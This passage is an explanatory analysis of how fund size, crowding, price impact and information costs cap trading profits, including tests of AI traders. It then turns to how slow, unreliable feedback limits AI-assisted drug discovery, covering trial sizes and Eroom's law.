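In Berk and Green's theory, managers stop at the best size, but real hedge funds often grow past it. Ardia and Barras estimate that funds create roughly 40 percent of the value they could. For the 1,729 funds they could model, the figures are $5.6 million a year against a possible $15.4 million. The average fund in this group managed the equivalent of $316 million, while its best size was $164 million.

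About half of the shortfall comes from low fees. The funds charged 3.1 percent a year on average, while the fee that would have earned them the most was 8.5 percent. Lower fees attract more money than the strategy can use. The other half comes from investors putting in more than even the low fees justified. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the calculation squares a noisy estimate of a and divides by an estimate of b that is sometimes close to zero. Both steps can make the possible value look larger than it is.

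The history of individual funds fits Berk and Green's account of money following success, except that investors put in too much. Funds with enough skill to cover their fees started with about 70 percent of their lifetime average capital and had more than 110 percent by the middle of their lives. The share of these funds that left investors worse off than the benchmark rose from 31 percent in the first fifth of their lives to 45 percent in the fourth. Investors then withdrew some money, and the share fell to nearly a third.

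Over the whole sample, investors kept only $0.5 million of the $5.7 million that the average fund created each year. This is close to Berk and Green's prediction of zero, but results varied widely among funds. Investors in about half of the funds did worse than the benchmark, and in 62 percent of those funds, the managers could have covered their fees if the fund had been smaller.

### More skill without better results

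A manager's alpha also depends on how many other people are looking for the same bargains. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management* (2015), Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor studied 3,126 American mutual funds that invested in stocks between 1979 and 2011. They found that as the industry grew, a fund of any given size did worse against its benchmark. The effect was stronger for funds that traded often, held volatile portfolios or bought shares of small companies, as one would expect if crowding makes trades more expensive.

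They then estimated what each fund would have earned on its first dollar if no other funds had existed. By this measure, the average fund's skill rose from 0.24 percent a month in 1979 to 0.42 percent a month in 2011, or from about 3 to 5 percent a year. Actual performance before fees showed no trend. Managers were getting better, but so were their competitors, and more money was invested in the same opportunities.

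In the straight-line model, industry growth has the same effect as a loss of skill. If S is the size of the industry and c is the damage that each unit of it does, then

α = a − cS − bw

and the best value becomes (a − cS)²/(4b). Suppose that crowding takes 2.5 points off the alpha of the $42 million fund described above. Its first-dollar alpha falls by a fifth, from 12.5 to 10 percent, but its best value falls by more than a third, from $2.6 million to $1.7 million.

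The rise in skill is a somewhat fragile inference. Performance was flat, so the estimate of skill rises only because Pástor and colleagues add back the lost performance they attribute to industry growth. Some of that loss could have come from other changes that made markets harder to beat over those three decades, such as cheaper computers or the rise of hedge funds.

A comparison of old and new funds gives their account some separate support. Funds up to three years old beat those more than ten years old by 0.9 percentage points a year before fees. Pástor and colleagues suggest that the newcomers were better educated or better at using new technology. A typical fund's performance declined as it aged, but this decline disappeared once they accounted for the industry's growth. Managers may have improved with experience, but the evidence is marginal.

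If every fund buys the same forecasting system, average alpha may stay unchanged, as with the job applicants who all write better letters. If only one fund buys it, that fund can do far better, because in the best case its profits rise with the square of a.

### Does a fund's own size matter?

The evidence that a mutual fund's own growth hurts its returns is less consistent than the evidence about the industry. Comparing large funds with small ones is misleading, because large funds may have better managers, which would hide any damage from size. Comparing each fund with itself over time avoids that problem, but funds grow after lucky years, so a return to normal performance can look like harm from growth. Pástor and colleagues found a negative effect of fund size with every method they tried, but the effect was not statistically significant with a method that avoids both problems.

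Reuter and Zitzewitz avoided the same difficulty in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* by using the star ratings that the research company Morningstar gives funds. Two funds with almost identical returns can end up on either side of a boundary between ratings. The fund with the extra star attracts more money, so it becomes larger for reasons that have little to do with skill. If size reduces returns, that fund should do worse afterwards, but they found little evidence that it does.

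Their design handles hidden skill well, but it tests only the effect of the growth that an extra star brings. A fund might invest that money by buying slightly more of what it already owns, with little effect on its returns, and still earn lower returns if it became ten times as large. Other studies, which Pástor and colleagues review, found that size reduced returns mainly in funds that hold rarely traded shares or shares in small companies. One study of 27 countries found that size hurt the returns of American funds but not foreign ones.

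In 2021 Adams, Hayunga and Mansi challenged the work of Pástor and colleagues, along with a 2018 paper by Min Zhu that had found a clearer effect of fund size. Taylor, Pástor and colleagues (2021), including Zhu, replied in *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management*. They used statistical methods that give less weight to extreme observations, and again found that returns fell with both fund size and industry size. Correcting for possible data errors did not change this finding. The reply answers the objection that a few extreme returns produced the result, but it does not explain why Reuter and Zitzewitz's test gave a different one.

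The dispute is about how large b is for ordinary mutual funds at ordinary sizes. Most of these funds trade widely held shares, so b may well be too small to detect when a fund grows by a few percent, though nobody in the debate thinks that a manager who does well with $50 million could do equally well with $50 trillion.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund looks like an exception to this pattern. It returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, as Whyte (2020) reported in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*. The fund charges 5 percent of assets and 44 percent of the remaining profits, according to Rekenthaler (2017) in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*. After fees, it still made between 35 and 40 percent a year.

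Medallion holds thousands of positions at a time, some for as long as a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. It also uses a lot of cheap leverage, which raises its percentage return but not the most it can earn in dollars.

The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 and left to grow at Medallion's returns before fees would have become about $400 million by the end of 2018. At the same returns, $1 million would have become about $4 trillion, more than anyone could have earned by trading this way. Medallion's managers have never tried to grow the fund like this. They stopped taking outside money in 1993, later bought out the remaining outside investors, and pay out nearly all the fund's profits.

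Whyte reports that Renaissance's Medallion fund stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, although it earned more than 29 percent after fees every year. Even at 29 percent, nine years of reinvested profits would have turned $10 billion into almost $100 billion. Rekenthaler puts the fund's size in 2017 at only $3.5 billion. Renaissance declined to comment for Whyte's article, so outsiders cannot easily settle which figure is right, but both imply that the fund limits its size.

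Medallion fits the straight-line model better than its high returns suggest. In Berk and Green's account, alpha after fees disappears because investors keep adding money. Medallion has shut out that money, so its high returns can last, and its owners receive the rent both as investors and through fees. If they have chosen the size that makes the most money, the model implies that the alpha on the first dollar invested is about twice the alpha they earn.

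Skill has also raised Medallion's cap considerably. A 66 percent return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, more than a thousand times the value-added of the average hedge fund in Ardia and Barras's sample. The comparison is crude, because it treats all of Medallion's profit as alpha and uses an average return that includes years when the fund was much smaller. It still shows that a fund can make enormous private gains despite a limit on its size. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Medallion is a technology business that needs some capital but not a lot, and that it is better compared with high-speed trading firms than with ordinary funds.

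In 2018, Renaissance's larger funds for outside investors earned far less than its Medallion fund. Medallion gained 76 percent, while the Institutional Equities fund gained 8.5 percent and the Institutional Diversified Alpha fund 3.2 percent. Rekenthaler reports a narrower gap for 2016, with returns after fees of 25 percent for Medallion, 21.5 percent for Institutional Equities and 10.7 percent for Diversified Alpha. However, the Medallion figure conflicts with Whyte's report that the fund returned more than 29 percent in every year from 2010 to 2018.

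The recent results of Renaissance's public funds are also mixed. Taub (2025) reported in *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* that the Institutional Equities fund was up only 2.3 percent for 2025 by the end of November. In the first ten months of 2026, Institutional Equities gained 12.3 percent and Diversified Alpha gained 22.4 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. These are total returns, and the equities fund mostly owns shares, so part of its gain in any year comes from the market as a whole.

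Renaissance's larger funds use different strategies from Medallion, as one would expect if Medallion's strategy could not absorb more money. But Renaissance's employees own Medallion, so they also have a reason to keep their best ideas for it, which may explain part of the difference in returns. Outsiders cannot separate the two explanations without knowing which of Medallion's trades the larger funds could have copied.

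The cap also affects Medallion's owners. As Rekenthaler points out, they have to invest the fund's payouts elsewhere, where the money will probably earn much less.

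## How much a perfect forecaster could take from a market

A fund's alpha shrinks as the fund grows, partly because its own orders move prices. This would happen even to a trader who was never wrong. Suppose she knows today what a share will cost tomorrow. If the price is going to rise, she buys, but her buying pushes today's price towards tomorrow's. Her profit depends on how much she can buy before the two prices meet.

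### What it costs to act on a forecast

Investors who want to buy a lot of a share usually split the order into small pieces and place them over minutes or hours. On average, the price moves between the first piece and the last by

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here I is the price impact as a fraction of the price, Q is the dollar size of the whole order, and V is the dollar value of all trading in the share that day. The share's daily volatility, σ, is the size of a typical day's price move, and Y is a constant close to one. Under this square-root law, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

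Some of the best evidence comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which gave researchers data that identify who placed each order. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, studied 100 heavily traded stocks and funds from 2012 to 2018. The square-root law fitted the real orders, and it fitted equally well when they shuffled the traders' identities so that each artificial "large order" was a string of unrelated trades. They conclude that price impact is essentially mechanical and does not depend on what the buyer knows. If so, skilled and unskilled traders pay the same, on average, to buy the same amount.

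Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares. The public record does not show who placed which order, so Vasaikar inferred which trades belonged to the same order. Among the 1,012 large orders reconstructed, the best-fitting exponent was 0.50, a square root, with a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.66. The estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for a known bias in the method. One stock is a small sample, but the result rules out impact that grows in proportion to order size.

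The law has a limited range. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, examined 7.7 million orders from American institutions and found that the law holds fairly well for orders between about 0.1 and 10 percent of a day's trading. Above 10 percent, impact seemed to level off. They suspect this is an illusion, which could arise if investors buy more when the price happens to be falling, so it is not good evidence that enormous orders are cheap.

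### The best trade for a given edge

Let μ be the gain that the trader expects on a share before her own buying moves the price. Because impact follows a square root, the average dollar she spends suffers two-thirds of the final impact. Her expected profit is

Qμ − ⅔QYσ√(Q/V)

She should keep buying until the impact on the last dollar equals μ, which gives a best order of

Q* = V(μ/Yσ)²

and a profit of Q*μ/3. Suppose that a very heavily traded share has V = $10 billion, σ = 2 percent and Y = 1.

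| Expected gain, μ | Best order | Share of the day's trading | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $25 million | 0.25% | $8,000 |
| 0.2% | $100 million | 1% | $67,000 |
| 0.4% | $400 million | 4% | $533,000 |
| 0.63% | $1 billion | 10% | $2.1 million |
| 2% | $10 billion | 100% | $67 million, if the law still held |

Over this range, doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight, because the trader earns twice as much on each dollar and can invest four times as many dollars.

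A share with a daily volatility of 2 percent often moves by about that much in a day. To exploit such a move fully, a perfect forecaster would have to buy as much as the whole market normally trades in a day. That is outside the range where the law has support, and no study has measured what it would do to the price. If she stopped at 10 percent of the day's trading, which is within that range, she would make about $16 million.

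These figures could easily be several times too low or too high. Profit is proportional to 1/Y², so Vasaikar's two estimates of Y would make it two or nine times as large. But the calculation also assumes that the trader can sell tomorrow without pushing the price down. If selling costs as much as buying, the most profitable order size and the profit both fall by three quarters.

Extra copies of the forecaster do not raise the total profit. Bucci and colleagues found that prices respond to the net total of everyone's orders, however many investors place them. Ten traders who spot the 0.2 percent edge and each buy $100 million would together push the price up by 0.63 percent and lose about $2 million in total. If each allowed for the other nine's orders, they would make about $19,000 in total, compared with $67,000 for one trader working alone.

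### When the other side reacts

Dealers called market makers quote the prices at which other people trade. They lose money whenever they sell to someone who knows the price is about to rise. They cannot tell which buyers know this, but they can make large orders more expensive for everyone.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market in which one trader has private information about a share's value. Noise traders, who know nothing useful, buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders, and competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of the value. In the simplest version, everyone trades once, and each dollar of net buying raises the price by λ.

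If the informed trader expects the value to be m above the starting price and buys x, her profit is x(m − λx). She does best at x = m/(2λ), which closes half the gap, and she earns m²/(4λ). Market makers break even when

λ = ρσ_v/(2σ_u)

where σ_v is the uncertainty about the value, σ_u is the typical size of net noise trading, and ρ is the accuracy of her information, measured by its correlation with the true value. Her average profit is then

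½ρσ_uσ_v

Kyle's trader knew the value exactly, so ρ was 1. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (Viswanathan and Xing, 2026) covers imperfect information, and its results imply that profit rises in proportion to ρ.

The profit from perfect knowledge is therefore limited by how much uninformed traders trade. Suppose that net noise trading in the $10 billion share is typically $1 billion a day. A trader with an accuracy of 0.1 makes $1 million a day on average, and one who knows tomorrow's price makes $10 million. She could earn more only if there were more noise trading or the share's price were more uncertain. Profit grows only in proportion to accuracy here because market makers make trading more expensive as the informed trader gets better. If they didn't adjust, profit would grow with the cube of the edge.

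The formula is for a single round of trading. If the trader can instead buy continuously in tiny amounts, Kyle shows that she makes exactly twice as much and that the price reflects everything she knows by the end. Other traders may spread her information sooner and reduce her profit, as *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026) finds when it adds a few people who buy when prices rise. The basic model has no other equilibrium that would give a different limit. Kyle found the only one in which everyone follows straight-line rules, and *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) rules out any others.

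However, real price impact is not proportional to order size, and the shuffled orders from Tokyo are evidence against Kyle's view that impact comes from information. These objections weaken the formula more than the case for a cap, because short-term trading profits come out of somebody's losses, and market makers who keep losing will charge more or stop trading.

The cap also assumes that market makers know how good the informed trader is. Suppose they have set λ for someone with an accuracy of 0.1 when a perfect forecaster arrives. Until they notice, she makes $100 million a day on average, ten times the cap, mostly at their expense. But her typical order would be $10 billion, which would be hard to miss. She would have to give up much of this temporary profit to stay hidden.

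### Why some profit has to remain

If competition removed all the profit from trading on information, nobody would pay to collect any. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) uses this point to argue that prices cannot reflect everything people could find out. In its model, any trader can pay a cost, c, to learn something about an asset's return, and the others learn what they can from the price. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the research gives them less of an advantage. The number of traders who pay stops growing when that advantage is worth just c.

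For a particular kind of cautious trader, they solved the model exactly. The share of the knowable information that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

In this formula, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the ratio of the variation in returns that research can predict to the variation it cannot. When the cost of research is small, halving it roughly halves the information missing from prices. Noise trading does not appear in the formula because more of it attracts just enough extra researchers to cancel its effect.

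Cheap AI research would act like a fall in c, the cost of becoming informed. Prices would become more accurate, and the remaining profit would shrink until it just covered the lower cost. A trader whose research is much cheaper than everyone else's can keep the difference until rivals get the same tools. Grossman and Stiglitz also argue that markets become thin when nearly everyone is informed, since people with identical beliefs have less reason to trade. That would further lower the cap on what a better-informed trader could earn.

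In Viswanathan and Xing's model, the trader chooses how much to learn, and the cost rises without limit as her information approaches perfection, so she always stops short of it. She buys better information when there is more noise trading, so the amount of noise trading determines both how much information is worth buying and how much it earns.

### How fast a small account can grow

A trader with $10,000 is limited by how little money she has and the risk of losing it, since her trades are too small to noticeably move the price of Apple. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. If the wire is always right, the gambler can bet everything at even odds and double the money each time.

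If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything leads to ruin sooner or later. Let q be the probability that it is right and p the probability that it is wrong. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run with a bet of q − p of the total each time. The number of doublings per bet is then

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

A bettor whose wire is right 55 percent of the time grows their money by about 0.5 percent per bet. Growth rises to 2 percent per bet at 60 percent accuracy and to about 7 percent at 68 percent. Better forecasting is extremely profitable here, but growth remains limited unless the forecasts are perfect.

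A perfect stock forecaster who made 2 percent every trading day, without borrowing, would turn $1 million into $1 billion in about 17 months. By then, the effect of the forecaster's own trades on prices would matter far more than risk. Kelly's analysis of a gambler also assumes that the odds stay fixed, and Kelly noted that heavy betting on one outcome would lower its payout, and that the same was probably true in the stock market.

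Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, applies the rule to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI companies. Brown assumes a generous edge of 40 percent a year over cash, with volatility of 50 percent. The best leverage is the edge divided by the square of the volatility, or 1.6 times the fund's own money. At that leverage, the fastest growth a fund could expect is 17 percent in half a year. Situational Awareness reported a 439 percent return for the first half of 2026. Six days later, Citadel bought a large part of its shares in a rushed sale.

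Brown concludes that the return required luck, but this conclusion depends on the assumed edge. The growth limit rises with the square of the edge, so an edge of 80 percent would raise the limit from 38 to 260 percent a year. The forced sale is better evidence of excessive borrowing than the arithmetic is, regardless of what the fund's managers knew.

### How well AI systems trade

Traders can know tomorrow's news and still fail to profit from it. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game in which players see the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, without any mention of market moves, and then bet on American shares and government bonds. The game has 15 rounds, each using a real day between 2008 and 2022. In an earlier experiment, 120 people with financial training broke even on average, and about a sixth lost everything.

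The strongest version of Claude in the test guessed the direction correctly 68 percent of the time and turned $1 million into $3.3 million on average. The strongest version of Gemini was right 55 percent of the time but lost almost half its money, because it made very large bets with borrowed money. Elm Wealth then told the models to follow its book's advice on how much to bet. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, but it finished with $1.3 million.

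The game is only a rough guide to real trading. It covered just 15 different days, and the models' imaginary orders moved no prices. The models' answers may also have drawn on training data about some of those days, although Elm Wealth checked most of their written reasoning for cheating. Still, the results suggest that much of what moves prices overnight is missing even from the next day's newspaper, and that poor bet sizing can waste a real edge.

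Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, study AI traders mathematically. Their human traders each receive a private signal about an asset's value. The AI traders receive none. They learn by trial and error how much to buy at each price, and they all end up with the same strategy. The analysis identifies three forces that limit their profits:

- People have private information that the AI lacks.
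- Sophisticated people expect the AI to learn from prices, so they trade less aggressively and give less away.
- The AI traders buy and sell together, which increases their price impact.

As the number of AI traders grows, each one's profit falls to zero. The most sophisticated people always beat the AI. Even people who ignore what prices reveal do better than the AI, except when there is little noise trading and their own signals are of middling quality.

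Most of this follows from the assumption that the AI sees only prices. Dou and colleagues chose it to isolate what a machine can learn from prices, but real AI systems can also read company filings, news and much else. An AI that read them better than any analyst would be the trader with the private signal. The result about crowding is more general, since it requires only that many traders follow the same rule.

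One reason to expect such crowding, which Zhang (2025) gives in *Trading with the Devil*, is that few firms can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many will adapt the same one and inherit similar signals. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, estimate that a typical trading signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. But this estimate is not a measurement of how fast signals actually fade, because it comes from a model with settings they chose, including an AI adoption rate of 70 percent, and the fund returns in their tests are simulated.

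Trading on a pattern also hides the evidence a newcomer would need to find it. Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* gives the example of a clumsy seller who would normally push a share's price down by 1 percent. A trader who recognizes the pattern buys after the price has fallen 0.5 percent, and it recovers. Anyone who studies the data later sees a small dip and no obvious opportunity. An AI trained on past prices therefore learns from a market in which others have already taken many of the best trades.

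A trader can make more money in total by accepting a smaller annual profit to keep a signal secret for longer. In an example from the same essay, a trader can use a signal heavily and make $1 million a year with a 50 percent chance each year that someone copies it, or use it less and make $500,000 a year with a 20 percent chance. The signal lasts two years on average in the first case and brings in $2 million, while in the second it lasts five years and brings in $2.5 million. The decades of profits at Renaissance's Medallion fund suggest that a trader who keeps a method private can avoid crowding.

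### How large is the pool?

American share trading totals several hundred billion dollars a day. A rough model of the market is 50 shares like the one above, with $500 billion of daily trading in all. Under Kyle's single-round formula, a perfect forecaster would make $10 million a day from each share, or about $125 billion a year from all 50 over 250 trading days. Continuous trading would double that to about $250 billion.

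The main weakness of this estimate is the assumption that net noise trading equals 10 percent of all trading, because the result is proportional to that figure. The estimate is also probably too high. Share prices tend to move together, so orders in one share would reveal information about others. Noise traders would also lose a tenth of a percent or more of the value of everything traded, and some would presumably trade less. But the estimate leaves out bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares.

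Funds' actual results are much smaller. If all the hedge funds in Ardia and Barras's sample had operated at once and each had added the average amount, they would have made about $14 billion a year, in year-2000 dollars. This figure omits market makers and bank trading desks, so it understates what skilled traders already earn. A perfect forecaster who made only short-term trades could plausibly take several times as much as the funds do without coming close to owning the economy.

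### Ways around the limit

A trader can look for shares whose value is more uncertain. In Kyle's formula, private information about a 50 percent move is worth 25 times as much as information about a 2 percent move, if noise trading is the same. Noise trading is usually lower for the larger move, because the shares with the biggest surprises tend to belong to small companies. Suppose a drug company's value could rise or fall by 50 percent after a trial, and net noise trading in its shares is typically $10 million. Knowing the result in advance would be worth about $2.5 million. An AI that could work out many such results from public data would need a new one each time it wanted to make a profit like this.

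A trader can also benefit from publishing what she knows. If she discovers fraud at a company, she can bet against the shares and then release the evidence, so that the price falls sooner and her money is free for the next trade. Her profit on each trade still depends on how many shares she could sell before anyone else knew.

Longer horizons raise the cap more. Under the square-root law, an order's price impact depends little on how long the buying takes, so a patient trader can spread a huge order over many days. Suppose she knows that the share with $10 billion of daily trading is worth 6.3 percent more than its price, and that nobody else will realize this for six months. Her most profitable order is then $100 billion. At 10 percent of each day's trading, the order takes 100 trading days and earns $2.1 billion. That is $21 million a day, ten times the $2.1 million she would earn from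 a one-day edge a tenth as large.

This calculation extends the law to 100 days of buying, but Maitrier et al. and Bucci et al. measured orders that lasted a day at most. Over 100 days, other investors have time to notice the buying or reach the same conclusion themselves. The trader also needs far more capital and takes much longer to learn whether her forecasts are any good.

Starting a business, or buying one and running it better, avoids the limit that Kyle described because it creates value and does not require other traders to lose. The essay in Capital Gains argues that most of the money is made this way. A mind that could predict how rival traders will behave could also predict what would persuade people to buy a car or an apartment. The largest fortunes have come from owning software companies, especially ones that sell advertising, rather than from trading.

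A private stake is also safer from lenders. Brown notes that Situational Awareness kept its $5 billion holding in Anthropic through the forced sale because no lender would accept the private shares as security, so none could seize them. But a company that earns money by making things has to wait for customers, workers and suppliers, and its plans can fail years before any market price reflects the failure.

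## Drug discovery and the cost of slow feedback

A trader with a one-day forecast learns the next day whether it was right, while a drug designer may wait more than ten years. Only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review of new ways to test drugs.

In drug research, the speed of feedback is the time between starting a test and getting a result. Tests require animals and volunteers as well as money. The reliability of feedback is how well the result predicts whether patients will live longer or feel better, which are the outcomes that matter for a drug.

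Drug researchers can get fast, cheap feedback, but it is usually unreliable. In about a second, a computer can estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes one campaign that tested 138 million molecules this way in about 44,000 hours of processor time, which would cost a few thousand dollars at typical cloud prices. A good fit is only weak evidence that a molecule will help patients. Clinical trials provide much better evidence, but they take years.

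### From target to approval

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals. Phase I trials then check safety and dosage, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence.

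Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The dates in the table come from the company's 2024 paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and its later account of the Phase IIa trial, *AI Meets IPF*. The table also includes the plans Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

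| Stage | Rentosertib | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | About 18 months, from late 2019 | Thought, computing and chemistry |
| Tests before human trials | About a year | Cells and animals |
| Phase I | 78 healthy volunteers in the main trial | Volunteers' bodies |
| Phase IIa | 71 patients for 12 weeks each, June 2023 to August 2024 | Finding patients, then their lungs |
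| Gap between trials | August 2024 to September 2026 | Analysis, planning, money and permission |
| Phase III | 320 patients for 52 weeks each, September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | Finding patients, then their lungs |
| Application and review | Until September 2030 (planned) | Paperwork and regulators |

If the plan holds, rentosertib will have taken nearly 11 years, including 1.5 years for AI-assisted design. Companies traditionally need 2.5 to 4 years for that stage, so AI saved 1 to 2.5 years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

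Clinical development has recently slowed. Drugs spent a median of 10 years in it in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells health data, compared with 8.9 years in 2024 and 9.7 in 2023 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Part of the latest increase came from the gaps between trials, which grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*.

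Developing a drug costs more than $1 billion to $2 billion, and the 2026 review of testing methods attributes about 75 percent of the cost to failures. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026) counts 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main goal date in 2025, and puts the success rate for a single trial at 36 percent, up from 33 percent the year before.

### Faster design or better choices

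If a drug takes four years to design and six years to test in trials, AI that made design instant would cut the total from ten years to six, which is 1.67 times as fast. If 10 percent of drugs entering trials succeed, AI that raised the success rate to 20 percent would double the number of approved drugs from the same number of trial places.

The advantage of better choices is larger than it appears from these two numbers. If hospitals and budgets have room for 100 drugs to start trials each year, ten still succeed with instant design. Patients benefit from science that is four years newer, but they don't get more drugs. With better choices, they get 20 a year instead of ten.

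Better choices also have a higher ceiling than faster design, because perfect choices would multiply approvals by ten and faster design by at most 1.67. On real timetables, faster design would help even less. If the trials take 10 years, which is IQVIA's median, and design takes four, instant design would make the whole path only 1.4 times as fast.

The financial gain from better choices is somewhat smaller, because successful drugs go on to the most expensive trials. If failures account for 75 percent of spending, raising the success rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts the number of failures per approval from nine to four. The cost per approval then falls by about 42 percent, assuming the average failure still costs the same.

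### Why nobody can reason a trial away

Patients get better or worse for many reasons that have nothing to do with their treatment, so researchers have to average over a lot of them. To compare a drug with a placebo on a measure such as lung capacity, they need about this many patients in each group:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the drug's average effect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The values of z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of error the researchers accept. Many trials allow a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and aim for a 90 percent chance of detecting a real one. Then z₁ is 1.96, z₂ is 1.28, and n is about 21(σ/δ)².

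| Effect as a fraction of the standard deviation | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 525 |
| 0.1 | 2,100 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Cleverer researchers can look for a drug with a larger δ, or reduce σ by taking better measurements and recruiting patients who are more alike. But once they have chosen a drug, a measure and a group of patients, they need as many patients as anyone else. An AI that was already sure a drug worked would still have to convince regulators and doctors. Its best argument would be a record of correct predictions, which it could only build through earlier trials.

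When researchers measure survival, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. To detect a drug's effect, they need about 42/(ln h)² deaths, where h is the hazard ratio, the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate without it. Daraxonrasib, a pill for advanced pancreatic cancer that American regulators approved in August 2026, had a hazard ratio of 0.40, and patients on it survived for a median of 13.2 months instead of 6.6. Researchers can detect an effect that large with about 50 deaths, but they need about 840 if a drug lowers the death rate by only 20 percent.

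A trial that needs 840 deaths can reach that number quickly in advanced pancreatic cancer. If a disease kills only 2 percent of patients a year, researchers would have to follow about 8,400 people for five years. Trials therefore have to be largest and longest when the effect is small and the disease is slow, which is common in the prevention of heart disease and dementia.

### Why better tools produced fewer drugs

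Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold after inflation. This trend became known as Eroom's law, which reverses the spelling of Moore's law, the name for the rapid improvement of computer chips. The tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. DNA sequencing, for example, became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

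A weak link like those in Benjamin Jones's formula can explain why better tools achieved little, but it can't explain an 80-fold decline, so something must also have become harder. One possible cause is competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, the drug works as well as before at perhaps a tenth of the price, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat a cheap and excellent rival. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, notes that these generic drugs have risen from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 percent. Rules and ethics have also changed. Scannell says that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been very productive but would horrify people today.

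Scannell and Bosley (2016) propose in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the tests researchers use to choose drugs have become less reliable on average. They measure this reliability, which they call predictive validity, by the correlation between molecules' scores on a test and their eventual performance in people. In their model, scores and performance each follow a bell curve, and researchers pick the molecules with the highest scores. The table shows the chance, under this model, that a chosen molecule works when 1 percent of all molecules would work.

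| Correlation between test and outcome | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

Suppose a laboratory picks the best of every 10,000 molecules, using a test with a correlation of 0.4. If it screens ten times as many, the chance that its choice works rises from 21 to 28 percent. If it instead raises the correlation to 0.5, the chance rises to 35 percent, the same as if it had screened a hundred times as many. When the correlation is only 0.1, even screening a hundred times as many hardly helps. Yet Scannell and Bosley think most drug researchers would dismiss a change of 0.1 as noise.

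Good tests of candidate drugs may tend to fall out of use because they succeed. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure led researchers to effective drugs, which became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to look for more. Bad tests can stay in use for decades because they never lead researchers to a drug that would make them unnecessary. Companies are left with diseases, such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which no good test exists.

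This hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has measured these correlations over sixty years. The model shows that a small decline in reliability could cancel huge gains in speed, but not that reliability did decline. The recovery since 2010 fits the idea fairly well. Annual approvals in America have roughly doubled from 20 or 30, and Scannell credits genetic methods that match a disease's cause to the patients who have it, especially in rare diseases. But these newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients each, and in a count of approvals, a drug for a few hundred people has the same weight as a Covid vaccine.

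### How AI-discovered drugs have performed

In early results, AI-discovered drugs beat the usual success rates by much more in Phase I than in Phase II. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, compared with historical rates of 40 to 65 percent. With only 24 molecules, the true rate could plausibly be about 70 to 96 percent. For Phase II, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a success rate of 40 percent for AI-discovered drugs and an industry average of 29 percent. The AI figure is based on only ten completed trials, so the true rate could be 20 percent or 65 percent.

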